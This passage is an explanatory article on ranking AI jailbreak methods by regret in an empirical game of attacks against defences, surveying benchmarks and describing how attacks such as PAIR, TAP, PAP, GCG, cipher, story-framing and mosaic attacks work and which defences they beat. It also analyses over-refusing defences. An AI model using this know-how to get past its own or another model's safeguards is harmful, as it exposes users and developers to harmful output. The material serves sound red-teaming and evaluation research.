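# Scoring AI red-teaming methods by regret against a population of defenders instead of success against one target

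## How red-teaming methods are compared, and what an empirical game is

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. For AI systems such as chatbots, it mostly means looking for prompts that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers have built many automatic methods for finding such prompts. They usually rank these methods by their success rate against one fixed model, or their average success rate over a fixed list of models. An alternative is to treat attacks and defended models as the two sides of a game and score each attack by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best attack against the defenders that matter.

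Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name "red-teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and from the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified systems. Their working definition of AI red-teaming is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. Ranking attack methods is part of the search for faults in individual models. They complain that red-teaming has shrunk to this search, when it began as a way of questioning a whole plan.

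### The parts of a comparison

Suppose a team runs a chatbot and wants to know which of two attacks is more dangerous. It lists 50 requests that the chatbot should refuse, such as writing a phishing email in the name of a bank. Each request is a *goal*. An *attack method* is a procedure that turns a goal into prompts meant to make the chatbot comply. Attack A puts the request inside a short story and asks the chatbot for the next scene. Attack B writes the request in a cipher and asks the chatbot to decode and answer it. The *target* is the chatbot plus any defence the team has added, in this case a filter that catches most coded messages.

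The team allows each attack ten model calls per goal, which is the *query budget*. A *judge* then decides which responses count as successful attacks. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches the response for set phrases, or another language model. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the fraction of goals on which the judge finds a success. If the judge finds a success for attack A on 40 of the 50 goals and for attack B on 15, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.3.

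A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, and a jailbreaking method is more general than any one prompt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) describes such a method as a process that takes in a system, a set of prompts and a judge, and returns a set of transformations that an attacker can apply to harmful requests. The attacker may develop these transformations on the target itself or on a stand-in. If the attacker uses a stand-in, the attack has to transfer to the target.

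The query budget matters because ASR in its common form credits an attack with a goal as soon as one attempt works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1 \text{ for some } t\le K_i\,\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of goals, $q_i$ is one goal, $y_{it}$ is the target's response to attempt $t$ at that goal, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $K_i$ is the number of attempts allowed on goal $i$, which can be smaller than the overall cap $K$ because an attack may stop early. If attempts are independent and each works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p=0.01$, the same attack has a 1% chance of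 success in one attempt and about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90.

$K$ also leaves out some of the model calls an attack makes, since it counts only the target's responses. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. One of the attacks, PAIR, is allowed up to nine responses per goal from the target, but it also uses a second model to rewrite the prompts and a third to score each round. A comparison has to state whether those helper calls count toward the query budget.

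### What benchmarks do with these parts

A benchmark fixes the goals, the judge and the conditions for generating responses so that different attacks can be compared. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 attack methods against 33 target models and defences, using a common list of 510 harmful behaviours as goals and fixed classifiers as the judge. It ranked both attacks and models by average ASR. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack.

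According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), attack success rate (ASR) was first used for adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that fool a neural network, and jailbreak researchers later adopted it. Maple and colleagues know its limitations but keep it because it is easy to interpret and allows comparison with earlier work. Their benchmark has 264 goals, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories. They send every goal to eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), in plain form and then under attack, and report results for eleven attacks.

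The judge in this benchmark is an ensemble of language models. It first checks for a refusal and decodes any response in a cipher or an unusual format. It then scores how far the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and how far it would help somebody carry out the act, and a threshold rule turns the two scores into a verdict. On average over the eight models, role-play and template attacks drew an unsafe response 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, like attack B's cipher, did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues publish these figures only as averages and withhold the breakdown of attack categories by model, so readers cannot tell whether role-play leads on all eight models or has the highest average because of a few.

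Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger grid, PandaBench, with 19 attacks and 49 models, with and without added defences. It used more than three billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The strongest attack, a form of random search, had an average success rate of 24%, compared with 15% for a template called AIM and 13% for a method that rewrites the request in the past tense. Shen and colleagues describe their set-up as a system of attackers, defenders, target models and judges, which is close to the language of games. But their formal objective covers only the choice of model and defence to make attacks fail, and doesn't include an attacker who chooses the attack to make it succeed.

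### A game with two attacks and two defences

Give the invented team a second defence. It takes away the filter and instead trains the chatbot further to refuse harmful requests in fictional dress. It then repeats the experiment with the same 50 goals, and this time attack A succeeds on 10 of them and attack B on 30. The four success rates make a *payoff table*:

| | Defence 1 (filter) | Defence 2 (extra training) |
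|---|---|---|
| Attack A (story) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attack B (cipher) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each entry is a *cell*, which pairs one attack method with one target. The same chatbot under a different defence counts as a different target. Attack A is stronger against the filter and B is stronger against the retrained model, so two teams that each tested only one of these defences would report opposite rankings, even though both had measured correctly.

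Suppose an attacker chooses the row and a defender chooses the column, and neither sees the other's choice. The attacker wants the number in the cell to be high and the defender wants it to be low. No pair of fixed choices is stable. The attacker does best against defence 1 with A, but if the attacker always uses A, the defender should switch to defence 2, which cuts the success rate from 0.8 to 0.2. The attacker should then switch to B, which raises it to 0.6. The defender should then return to defence 1, which lowers it to 0.3, and A is again the better attack.

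What settles the chase is randomising. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's strategies. Say the attacker plays A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. The expected success rate is then

- against defence 1: $0.8p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.5p$
- against defence 2: $0.2p+0.6(1-p)=0.6-0.4p$

The attacker does not know which defence it will face, so it wants to make the smaller of these two numbers as large as possible. Success against defence 1 rises with $p$ while success against defence 2 falls, so the smaller number is largest where the two are equal. Setting $0.3+0.5p=0.6-0.4p$ gives $0.9p=0.3$, hence $p=1/3$. The attacker then succeeds at a rate of $7/15$, about 0.47, whatever the defender does.

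If the defender plays defence 1 with probability $q$, attack A succeeds at a rate of $0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.6q$ and attack B at $0.3q+0.6(1-q)=0.6-0.3q$. The defender wants to minimise the larger of these two rates, which is again smallest where they are equal, so $0.9q=0.4$ and $q=4/9$. Both attacks then succeed at a rate of $7/15$, the same as before. Game theorists call this rate the *value* of the game.

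These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, or *equilibrium* for short, which is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither side gains by switching alone. Here, A and B do equally well against the defender's mixture, and the two defences do equally well against the attacker's mixture, so neither side has a better option.

The *support* of an equilibrium is the set of strategies that it plays with positive probability. In this game the support includes every strategy in the table, but an equilibrium can leave some strategies out. Suppose the attacker also has an attack C, with a success rate of 0.4 on defence 1 and 0.3 on defence 2. C beats B against the filter and beats A against the retrained model, so it is not the worst attack against either defence. But its success rate against the defender's mixture is $\tfrac{4}{9}\times 0.4+\tfrac{5}{9}\times 0.3$, or about 0.34, which is 0.12 lower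 than that of A and B. Giving C any weight would lower the attacker's success rate, so C stays outside the support and the equilibrium is the same as without it.

### What makes a game empirical

In a textbook game, the payoffs are given or follow from the rules. No formula gives the success rate of a story prompt against a retrained chatbot, so the only way to learn it is to run the prompt against the chatbot and count the successes.

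An *empirical game* is a game whose payoffs come from running strategies against each other. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey the methods for building and solving such games. The most direct method runs each combination of strategies repeatedly and uses the average payoffs. One of their examples is a series of auctions with three bidders, each of whom bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next item would add to their holdings. Wellman et al. ran 10,000 simulations of the possible combinations, tabulated the average payoffs, and found that the only equilibrium in which each bidder sticks to one strategy has all three bidding 0.3.

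In red teaming, a run is one attack on one goal against one target, its payoff is the judge's score of 1 or 0, and the average over goals is an ASR. The tables that red-teaming benchmarks already compile can therefore serve as empirical games, provided they report individual cells and not only averages across them. Filling the cells takes many model calls. The toy table, at 50 goals and ten calls per goal, needs up to 2,000, and PandaBench has 931 pairs of attack and model before anyone adds a defence.

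The *population* of an empirical game is the set of attacks and targets that the analyst includes. Wellman and colleagues stress that the population is nearly always a small part of what the players could do, and that the estimated payoffs contain sampling noise. An equilibrium of the game is therefore an equilibrium only among the included strategies, given the estimated payoffs.

Empirical game-theoretic analysis grew out of research on automated trading. Wellman and colleagues trace the earliest published game model with payoffs estimated by simulation to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, on bidding strategies for agents forming a supply chain. Walsh then joined a group at IBM, and their joint 2002 paper was the first to openly advocate looking for equilibria in games derived by simulation. The name came from a research programme at the University of Michigan, and "empirical"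 distinguished the method from the game theory of the time, which deduced its results from a stated model.

Much of the Michigan work concerned the Trading Agent Competition, in which research groups entered trading programs in simulated markets. The groups had built their programs independently and on different principles, and a program's success depended on which others it competed against, so researchers often needed to build an empirical game afterwards to understand the results. One such analysis helped explain why the 2003 tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting. Attack methods and defences are similarly developed by separate groups who did not design them to be compared with each other.

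Averaging an attack's scores over a benchmark's targets is equivalent to scoring it against a defender who uses every target equally often. In the toy game, this average puts A ahead of B, 0.5 to 0.45, but the ranking depends entirely on the weights. With the four cells unchanged, A scores higher than B when defence 1 has more than $4/9$ of the weight and lower when it has less. The two attacks tie at exactly $4/9$, which is the defender's equilibrium mixture. We therefore have to decide which defender attacks should be scored against before we can say which attack is better.

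## What success against one fixed target does and does not show

Chouldechova and colleagues open with an invented research team that tests two jailbreaking methods on one system. The team's own method, T, has an attack success rate of 0.65, and an existing method, C, has 0.40. The team would like to conclude that T is the better method. The numbers alone establish only that the judge counted more successes for T in this experiment. Even if the list of goals is long enough to rule out chance, the team needs four premises to get from there to "better":

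1. The two rates estimate the same quantity.
2. The goals on the list stand for the goals that matter, and the judge can tell success from failure.
3. T's lead on this target carries over to the other targets that matter.
4. The method with the higher success rate is the more useful one.

### The same quantity for both methods

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the team's claim to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The trial's researchers use these rates to estimate survival in a wider population of patients. The quantity a measurement is meant to estimate is its *estimand*. If the trial had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one, the estimands would differ, and adding more patients would not make the comparison valid.

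For a jailbreak, the estimand is a probability of success. Chouldechova and colleagues define it through a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

- a criterion $s$ that says correctly whether a response counts as a success,
- a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over harmful requests,
- the conditions under which the attacker works, such as its access to the target and its resources.

In the simplest case, where the attacker gets one response per request, the estimand is

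$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P));P)=1\,\big].$$

Here $P$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, $\tau(P)$ is the attack's rewrite of $P$, and $L(\tau(P))$ is the target's response. In an experiment, the judge stands in for $s$ and the list of goals stands in for $\mathcal{D}$. Comparing two success rates makes sense only if comparing their estimands would, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its own estimand.

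Published comparisons do break the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against the model Llama 2 13B Chat, while GCG, an established method, succeeded on 31%. For GCG, they optimised a suffix for each request over 500 steps, then drew one response to the final prompt. For Generation Exploitation, they drew eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 responses. With that many tries, even a 1% chance per response yields at least one success about 98% of the time. The comparison is therefore between GCG's success rate on a single response and roughly a best-of-392 rate for Generation Exploitation. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using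 suffixes from its 500 steps.

They then checked how much the decoding settings contributed by drawing 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

Both results can hold because of how success is spread over requests. If two requests have success probabilities of 0.4 and 0 per response, the average is 0.2, and an attacker with 49 tries at each almost certainly succeeds on the first and never on the second, for a success rate of 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the average is still 0.2, but the attacker almost certainly succeeds on both, for a rate of nearly 1. More randomness had this kind of effect in the experiment, lowering the probability for many requests and raising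 it slightly above zero for others.

Repetition alone can therefore look like a strong attack. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues counted a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they tried each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each unmodified request 50 times with highly random sampling and got 83%. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But if a method cannot beat 50 plain repetitions, its success rate is not evidence that its rewriting of the requests helps.

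### The choice of goals

A success rate also depends on what the attacker asks for. The 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison included ten on political activities, which were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed, including a request for policy proposals for a candidate's campaign. A method can score well on such requests without getting a model to do anything harmful.

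Even when every goal is harmful, the mix of goals can decide which method leads. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 goals in ten categories. Two of the attacks, TAP and PAP, ran in full on all three models. TAP uses an attacking model to search through a branching set of rewritten prompts, guided by the target's responses. PAP makes a single attempt at persuasion. Against the model Fable 5.1, TAP succeeded on 8.75% of goals and PAP on 7.63%. But PAP led by 15.7% to 11.3% on criminal and economic goals, which make up about 13% of the list. Based on the published counts, PAP would lead overall if these goals made up more than roughly 31% of the list and the target, judges and success rates in each category stayed the same.

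The judge can change the winner too: Nguyen and colleagues found that the leading attack depended on the procedure for judging responses.

### From one target to others

Suppose the team has dealt with all this and T really does beat C on its target. A table of results for many attacks against many targets can show whether T also beats C on other targets.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models, with one list of goals and one judge. The most successful attack on GPT-5.1, called JAIL-CON-CIT, succeeded on 94% of goals. On GPT-OSS-120B it succeeded on none, while an attack called Mousetrap succeeded on 82%. Whole families of attacks changed places as well. One family revises its prompts in light of the target's responses. Another draws many candidate prompts and keeps the best. Their average success rates on two of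 the models were:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Revising from responses | 71.5% | 26.8% |
| Sampling many candidates | 45.0% | 50.9% |

As in the toy game, the better choice depends on the target. OpenAI made all three of these models, so a ranking may not transfer even between models from the same developer.

There are two reasons to be suspicious of this table. First, Fang and colleagues ran each attack with its own default settings, so some attacks may have had more attempts than others, as with GCG. But each attack kept the same settings for both models, so the budget alone cannot explain why the order flips. Second, a rebuilt attack may be weaker or stronger than the original. When Fang and colleagues repeated the original experiments, their success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction, which is small compared with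 a fall from 94% to zero.

Other studies give less detailed evidence that the best attack depends on the target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran four attacks on 29 target models. With equal query budgets, TAP and the prompt-rewriting method PAIR did best overall, but PAP and Crescendo, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, did better on the more robust targets. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, compared 70 attacks across 15 models and found that the most effective attacks on two of the models differed from those on the rest.

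Panfilov and colleagues' main chart covers more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers are language models that write the prompts, and the chart gives only the highest success rate that any of the four attacks reached for each pair. It therefore shows which models make strong attackers, but not which attack method is best on each target.

The "method" being scored includes the model that writes its prompts. In the chart, an attacker model's average success across targets rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Crescendo's strong original results owed much to GPT-4, which wrote its prompts. If T used a stronger model to write its prompts than C did, some of T's lead comes from that model.

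Other evidence suggests that rankings can carry over from one target to another. In Franco's study, TAP beat PAP on all three models, by 5.5 percentage points on Opus 4.8, 4.6 on Fable 5 and 1.1 on Fable 5.1. A newer model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the smaller gap there may not be due to the target alone. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares attacks that experts assembled with attacks that a random search assembled from the same pool of components. The experts' attacks had a higher average success rate on every model. Individual components were less consistent, with some working broadly and others varying by model and subject.

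An expert's selection beats a random one on every target, perhaps unsurprisingly, since both draw on the same tricks. When two attacks rely on different weaknesses, which one does better may depend on the target, because a target may have one weakness and not the other. A test on one target cannot show which of these situations the team is in.

### Averages over many targets

Large benchmarks such as HarmBench and PandaBench already use many targets, so the objection to testing on a single target does not apply to them. For these benchmarks, the relevant choice is between a uniform average over targets and a strategic weighting, which gives more weight to the targets a sensible defender would choose.

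Both are instances of the same formula. Let $u_{ij}$ be the success rate of attack $i$ on target $j$, and let $w_j$ be the weight on target $j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The attack's score is

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_j w_j\,u_{ij}.$$

With $m$ targets, a uniform average sets every $w_j$ to $1/m$.

For PandaBench, Shen and colleagues ran nine of the 12 defences in their software. They took 100 goals from an existing benchmark, ten in each of ten categories, and counted an attack as successful only if the judge scored the response 10 out of 10. Every attack or defence that needed a helper model used Llama-3.1-8B. This removes the difficulty with Crescendo, because no attack gets a better helper model than another. But the ranking applies to attackers who rely on one fairly small model, and a stronger one might help some attacks more than others.

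The benchmark averages success rates over targets that differ widely in robustness. Without added defences, the success rate over all attacks was below 3% on Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o and above 20% on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-1.7B, though some attacks succeeded unexpectedly often on particular proprietary models. Added defences typically cut success by a third to a half, with larger gains on the more vulnerable models. The benchmark's highest average, 24%, could come from an attack that works about a quarter of the time on every model, or from one that works half the time on half the models and never on the others. The two attacks would pose very different threats to a company running one of the robust models.

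When most targets are weak, a uniform average also ranks attacks mostly by their success on the weaker targets. Suppose a benchmark has 40 weak models and 9 strong ones. Attack X succeeds 60% of the time on the weak models and 1% on the strong ones. Attack Y succeeds 55% of the time on the weak models and 6% on the strong ones. X has the higher average, 49% to 46%, although Y succeeds six times as often on the strong models. Adding weak models, or near-copies of the weak ones already there, would widen X's lead.

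The same weighting can affect which attacks a benchmark contains. Maple and colleagues go through the documented variants of each attack and keep the configurations with the highest success rates across the models they evaluate. They sensibly bar any model that helped create or tune an attack from serving as a target. But this kind of selection is likely to drop a variant that is the best available against one robust model and poor against the rest, and reweighting the targets later cannot restore it.

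A further difficulty is that defences have drawbacks. Shen and colleagues found that some increased token use up to fivefold, and that some reduced the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. A uniform average over defences gives those too impractical for anyone to use the same weight as those everyone would use.

### Success rate and usefulness

The success rates of 0.65 for T and 0.40 for C don't show how much the two attacks overlap. If there were 100 goals and C's 40 successes all fell among T's 65, C would add nothing for a red team that already has T. If C instead succeeded on all 35 goals that T misses, the two together would cover every goal. A red team that can run several attacks should therefore look at which goals each attack succeeds on, and an attack with a lower rate may be the most valuable one to add.

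*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that when an attack has several variants, the usual practice of reporting only the one with the highest success rate is not enough. Different variants may succeed on different requests, so together they can succeed on more requests than the best variant does alone. The paper proposes reporting the spread of success rates across variants alongside the best rate, since an attack that works in almost any version is a different threat from one that works only after a long search for the right version.

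TAP leads PAP by 1.1 points on Fable 5.1, but it gets that lead through repeated rounds of search and scoring, while PAP makes one attempt. An attacker who pays for every call, or who risks being blocked after a few refusals, might reasonably prefer PAP. Which method is better can therefore depend on the attacker's budget, even when there is only one target.

### The case for a single target

Single-target success is still the correct measure for a developer testing one system that is about to ship. The developer wants to know how an attacker could break that system, so success on other companies' models is irrelevant. In the formula above, the right weight is 1 on that system and 0 on everything else, which makes an attack's score equal to its success rate on that system.

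An average over many targets could mislead the developer. In Fang and colleagues' results, attacks that put requests into formal structures such as code were the most effective class across all ten models, with a mean success rate of 66.0%. On GPT-OSS-120B, their mean was 2.1%. A tester who chose attacks by their overall average could have concluded that this model was nearly unbreakable and missed Mousetrap's 82% success rate on it.

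The developer also has little need to rank attacks beyond finding the strongest. Panfilov and colleagues use the highest success rate against each target, reasoning that one strong attacker is enough to breach an application. Counting the best of many attempts is also appropriate here if real attackers can try many times. The comparison with GCG was flawed because it counted that way for only one of the two methods.

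A success rate against one target applies to a deployed system only if the test used that system, with its filters and instructions in place, and only for the version tested. Franco queried the models through an interface without modelling those outer layers, and expects they would lower the success rates in practice. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, PAP's success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while TAP's success rate on child-safety goals fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. The attacker model also changed, so the exact size of these shifts is uncertain, but a stronger attacker alone would not easily explain why one rate rose and the other fell. Franco concludes that every version needs its own test, broken down by category of harm.

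A developer who is still choosing between defences has several targets to consider instead of one. The attack to worry about depends on which defence they pick, as it did with the story and cipher attacks on the filtered and retrained chatbots.

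## Turning attackers and defenders into a game: strategies, payoffs and who moves first

The game has two players, a developer who chooses between defences and an attacker who attacks the chosen system. Before computing an equilibrium, an analyst has to decide what each player's options are, what each player wants, and what each knows about the other's choice. These decisions can change the rankings produced from the same attack results.

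### What counts as a strategy

The narrowest option is to make each prompt a strategy, so that each row of the payoff table is one piece of text with a slot for the harmful request. These rows take little effort to test, but they leave out any attacker who revises their prompts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that a prompt from a fixed set never adjusts to the defence, while an attacker who reads the responses can learn where the defence holds and where it fails.

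For most comparisons, then, a row should be a whole attack method, including its rules for revising prompts. PAIR, for example, is one row even though it may send nine quite different prompts for one goal. Game theorists call such a complete plan a *pure strategy*. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses the same convention for attacks on computer networks, where one strategy is a complete policy for choosing an intruder's actions.

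The row also has to include the method's settings. PAIR with nine calls is a different strategy from PAIR with ninety, and using a strong helper model instead of a weak one also makes it a different strategy. No sharp line separates a new method from a variant of an old one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) treats an attack's variants as a single method and sets a query budget that divides evenly among them. An analyst could equally give every variant its own row.

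Many methods also involve chance. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) compares training algorithms whose results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Li and Wellman call each algorithm a *meta-strategy* because it takes a game and a seed and returns a strategy. They treat it as a mixture that picks one of its seeds uniformly at random, and resample the seeds to see how much the results depend on them.

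A method that trains an attacker model can be treated the same way. Suppose two training runs produce models that succeed on 70% and 30% of goals against the same target. The method's cell is 0.5, the average of the two. If the attacker can test both models and keep the better one, the cell is 0.7, but the strategy is then "train twice and keep the better", and the resources it uses include both training runs and the test.

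A program that chooses among attacks can also be a row in the payoff table. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) takes the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, ranks them for each harmful request, and tries them in that order. This scheduler can do better than any mixed strategy over the 30 attacks, because a mixed strategy picks an attack without using the request. A table with only the 30 attacks leaves the scheduler out.

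Each of the defender's columns is a model with its defences. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input filters, output filters, and changes to the model itself, such as fine-tuning or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

The target's strategy also includes how much of the conversation it remembers. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies *mosaic attacks*, which split a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. La Malfa and colleagues prove that when the same piece is harmless in one conversation but completes the harm in another, a defender that sees only the current prompt cannot both prevent all harm and answer the harmless user. A test that clears the conversation after every prompt would therefore measure a different target from one that keeps its history.

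### Why the payoff cannot be success rate alone

The toy game gave the attacker the attack success rate and the defender its negative. That makes it a *zero-sum* game, one in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Now let the defender add a target that refuses every request:

| | Filter | Extra training | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A (story) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Attack B (cipher) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

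The defender can now hold every attack's success rate to zero, so the value of the game is 0. Any weight on the filter or the retrained model would let some attack succeed, so in equilibrium the defender always plays the new target. Attacks A, B and C all score zero against it, although C fell 0.12 short of the other two in the original game. An attack that sends random letters would also score zero. All four have zero regret because none does worse than the best, so regret no longer ranks them.

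La Malfa and colleagues prove the same result for conversations of any fixed length, assuming only that a conversation consisting entirely of refusals never counts as harmful. A defender that always refuses, and is therefore useless to other users, is then in equilibrium with any attacker.

Leaving this target out by hand would not solve the problem, because a model that refuses 95% of requests, harmful or not, might hold every attack to a success rate of a few per cent and take all the weight in the same way. The payoffs therefore have to include a penalty for refusing harmless requests.

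With $u_{ij}$ again the success rate of attack $i$ on target $j$, let $f_j$ be the fraction of harmless requests that target $j$ refuses, and $c_{ij}$ the average number of queries that attack $i$ spends per goal on target $j$. The defender's payoff $D_{ij}$ and the attacker's payoff $A_{ij}$ are

$$D_{ij}=-u_{ij}-\beta f_j,\qquad A_{ij}=u_{ij}-\gamma c_{ij}.$$

The weight $\beta$ measures how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a successful attack, and $\gamma$ is the penalty for each query, in units of success rate. Pfister and colleagues propose scoring the defender by $(1-\lambda)Q+\lambda R$, where $Q$ is the fraction of attackers who fail, $R$ is the fraction of legitimate users who are never blocked, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If each session is a single prompt, then $Q=1-u_{ij}$ and $R=1-f_j$, and this formula ranks defences in the same order as $D_{ij}$ with $\beta=\lambda/(1-\lambda)$.

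Whether a defence is an improvement can depend on $\beta$, which the data cannot determine. La Malfa and colleagues trained three models to resist mosaic attacks and tested them on requests from outside the training set. For a Qwen model, the untrained attacker's success rate fell by 8.1 percentage points and wrongful refusals rose by 5.3. For a Gemma model, the success rate fell by 5.9 points and wrongful refusals rose by 10.5. By the formula, the training helped Qwen if $\beta$ is below about 1.5, but helped Gemma only if $\beta$ is below about 0.56. A developer who weights both kinds of error equally would therefore keep the Qwen defence and reject the Gemma one.

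Pfister and colleagues found that a defensive system prompt can also make answers worse without blocking anything, so for such defences $f_j$ needs to measure more than refusals. They suggest the drop in response length as one candidate.

### What the refusal cost does to the ranking

Suppose the filter wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, the retrained model 10%, and the third target all of them. If $\beta$ is below about 0.51, refusing everything is still the defender's best policy, and every attack has zero regret. Above that, the defender never chooses the always-refusing target in equilibrium and goes back to mixing the filter and the retrained model.

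The defender's mixture returns to exactly what it was before, $4/9$ on the filter and $5/9$ on the retrained model. This mixture has to make A and B equally attractive to the attacker, who doesn't care about wrongful refusals, so the filter's new advantage in refusals doesn't affect it. The advantage changes the attacker's mixture instead. At $\beta=1$ the attacker plays A with probability $7/18$ rather than $1/3$, which makes the filter less safe and cancels its advantage.

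In this game, the refusal cost affects attack scores only by changing which targets are in the support. Between 0.51 and 12, the exact value of $\beta$ makes no difference to any attack's regret, so an analyst doesn't need to choose it precisely within that range. Once $\beta$ passes 12, the retrained model drops out as well, the defender always uses the filter, and A beats B 0.8 to 0.3.

### When the game stops being zero-sum

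With penalties for wrongful refusals and queries included, the players' payoffs add up to $-\beta f_j-\gamma c_{ij}$. This sum differs from cell to cell, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Wrongful refusals lower only the defender's payoff, and queries lower only the attacker's.

This does less damage than it seems. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games *strategically equivalent* if every player's payoff differences between their own strategies are the same in both. Such games have the same equilibria. We can therefore add $\beta f_j$ to the attacker's payoff, because the attacker has no control over it. If attack $i$ always spends the same number of queries $c_i$, we can likewise add $\gamma c_i$ to the defender's payoff. The attacker then gets

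$$u_{ij}+\beta f_j-\gamma c_i$$

and the defender gets the negative of this, so the game is zero-sum again. Hwang and Rey-Bellet give contests as an example, in which players compete for a prize and each pays for their own effort.

The trick fails if the number of queries depends on both the attack and the target, as it usually does when an attack stops at its first success. If each attempt works with probability $p$ and the attack is allowed at most $K$ attempts, the expected number of attempts is $(1-(1-p)^K)/p$. With $K=10$, that is about two attempts when $p=0.5$ and about nine when $p=0.02$.

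An invented example shows what can go wrong. Attacks X and Y face targets 1 and 2, which have equal refusal rates. Target 1 detects Y early and ends the session, and target 2 does the same to X. An attack that runs to the end succeeds on 60% of goals but uses queries worth 0.2. One that the target cuts short succeeds on 50% and uses queries worth almost nothing.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
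| Attack X | success 0.6, attacker's payoff 0.4 | success 0.5, attacker's payoff 0.5 |
| Attack Y | success 0.5, attacker's payoff 0.5 | success 0.6, attacker's payoff 0.4 |

X against target 2 is an equilibrium because the attacker would lose 0.1 by switching to Y, and the defender would let more attacks through by switching to target 1. By the same reasoning, Y against target 1 is also an equilibrium. In the first equilibrium, X is the best attack and Y has a regret of 0.1, while the reverse is true in the second. The two attacks tie in a third, mixed equilibrium. The table alone does not determine which ranking to publish.

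The choice of equilibrium matters less in zero-sum games. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that any equilibrium strategy of one player in such a game forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, and that the payoffs are the same in every case. A zero-sum game can still have several equilibrium mixtures of targets, and an attack outside the support may do better against one than another, but the payoff it has to match is fixed. In other games, that payoff can also vary between equilibria. Li and Wellman deal with the ambiguity by picking the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly, but this is a convention and does not show that players would reach that equilibrium.

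Regret and exploitability can still be defined when the two sides value the same outcome differently. Lanier and colleagues define exploitability in such games as the larger of the two players' possible gains from deviating. To avoid choosing an equilibrium, however, an analyst can count each attack's full query budget against it, even if the attack uses fewer queries. The penalty then depends only on the attack. This is unfair to attacks that usually finish early, so it suits comparisons with a tight budget better than those with a generous one.

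### Who moves first

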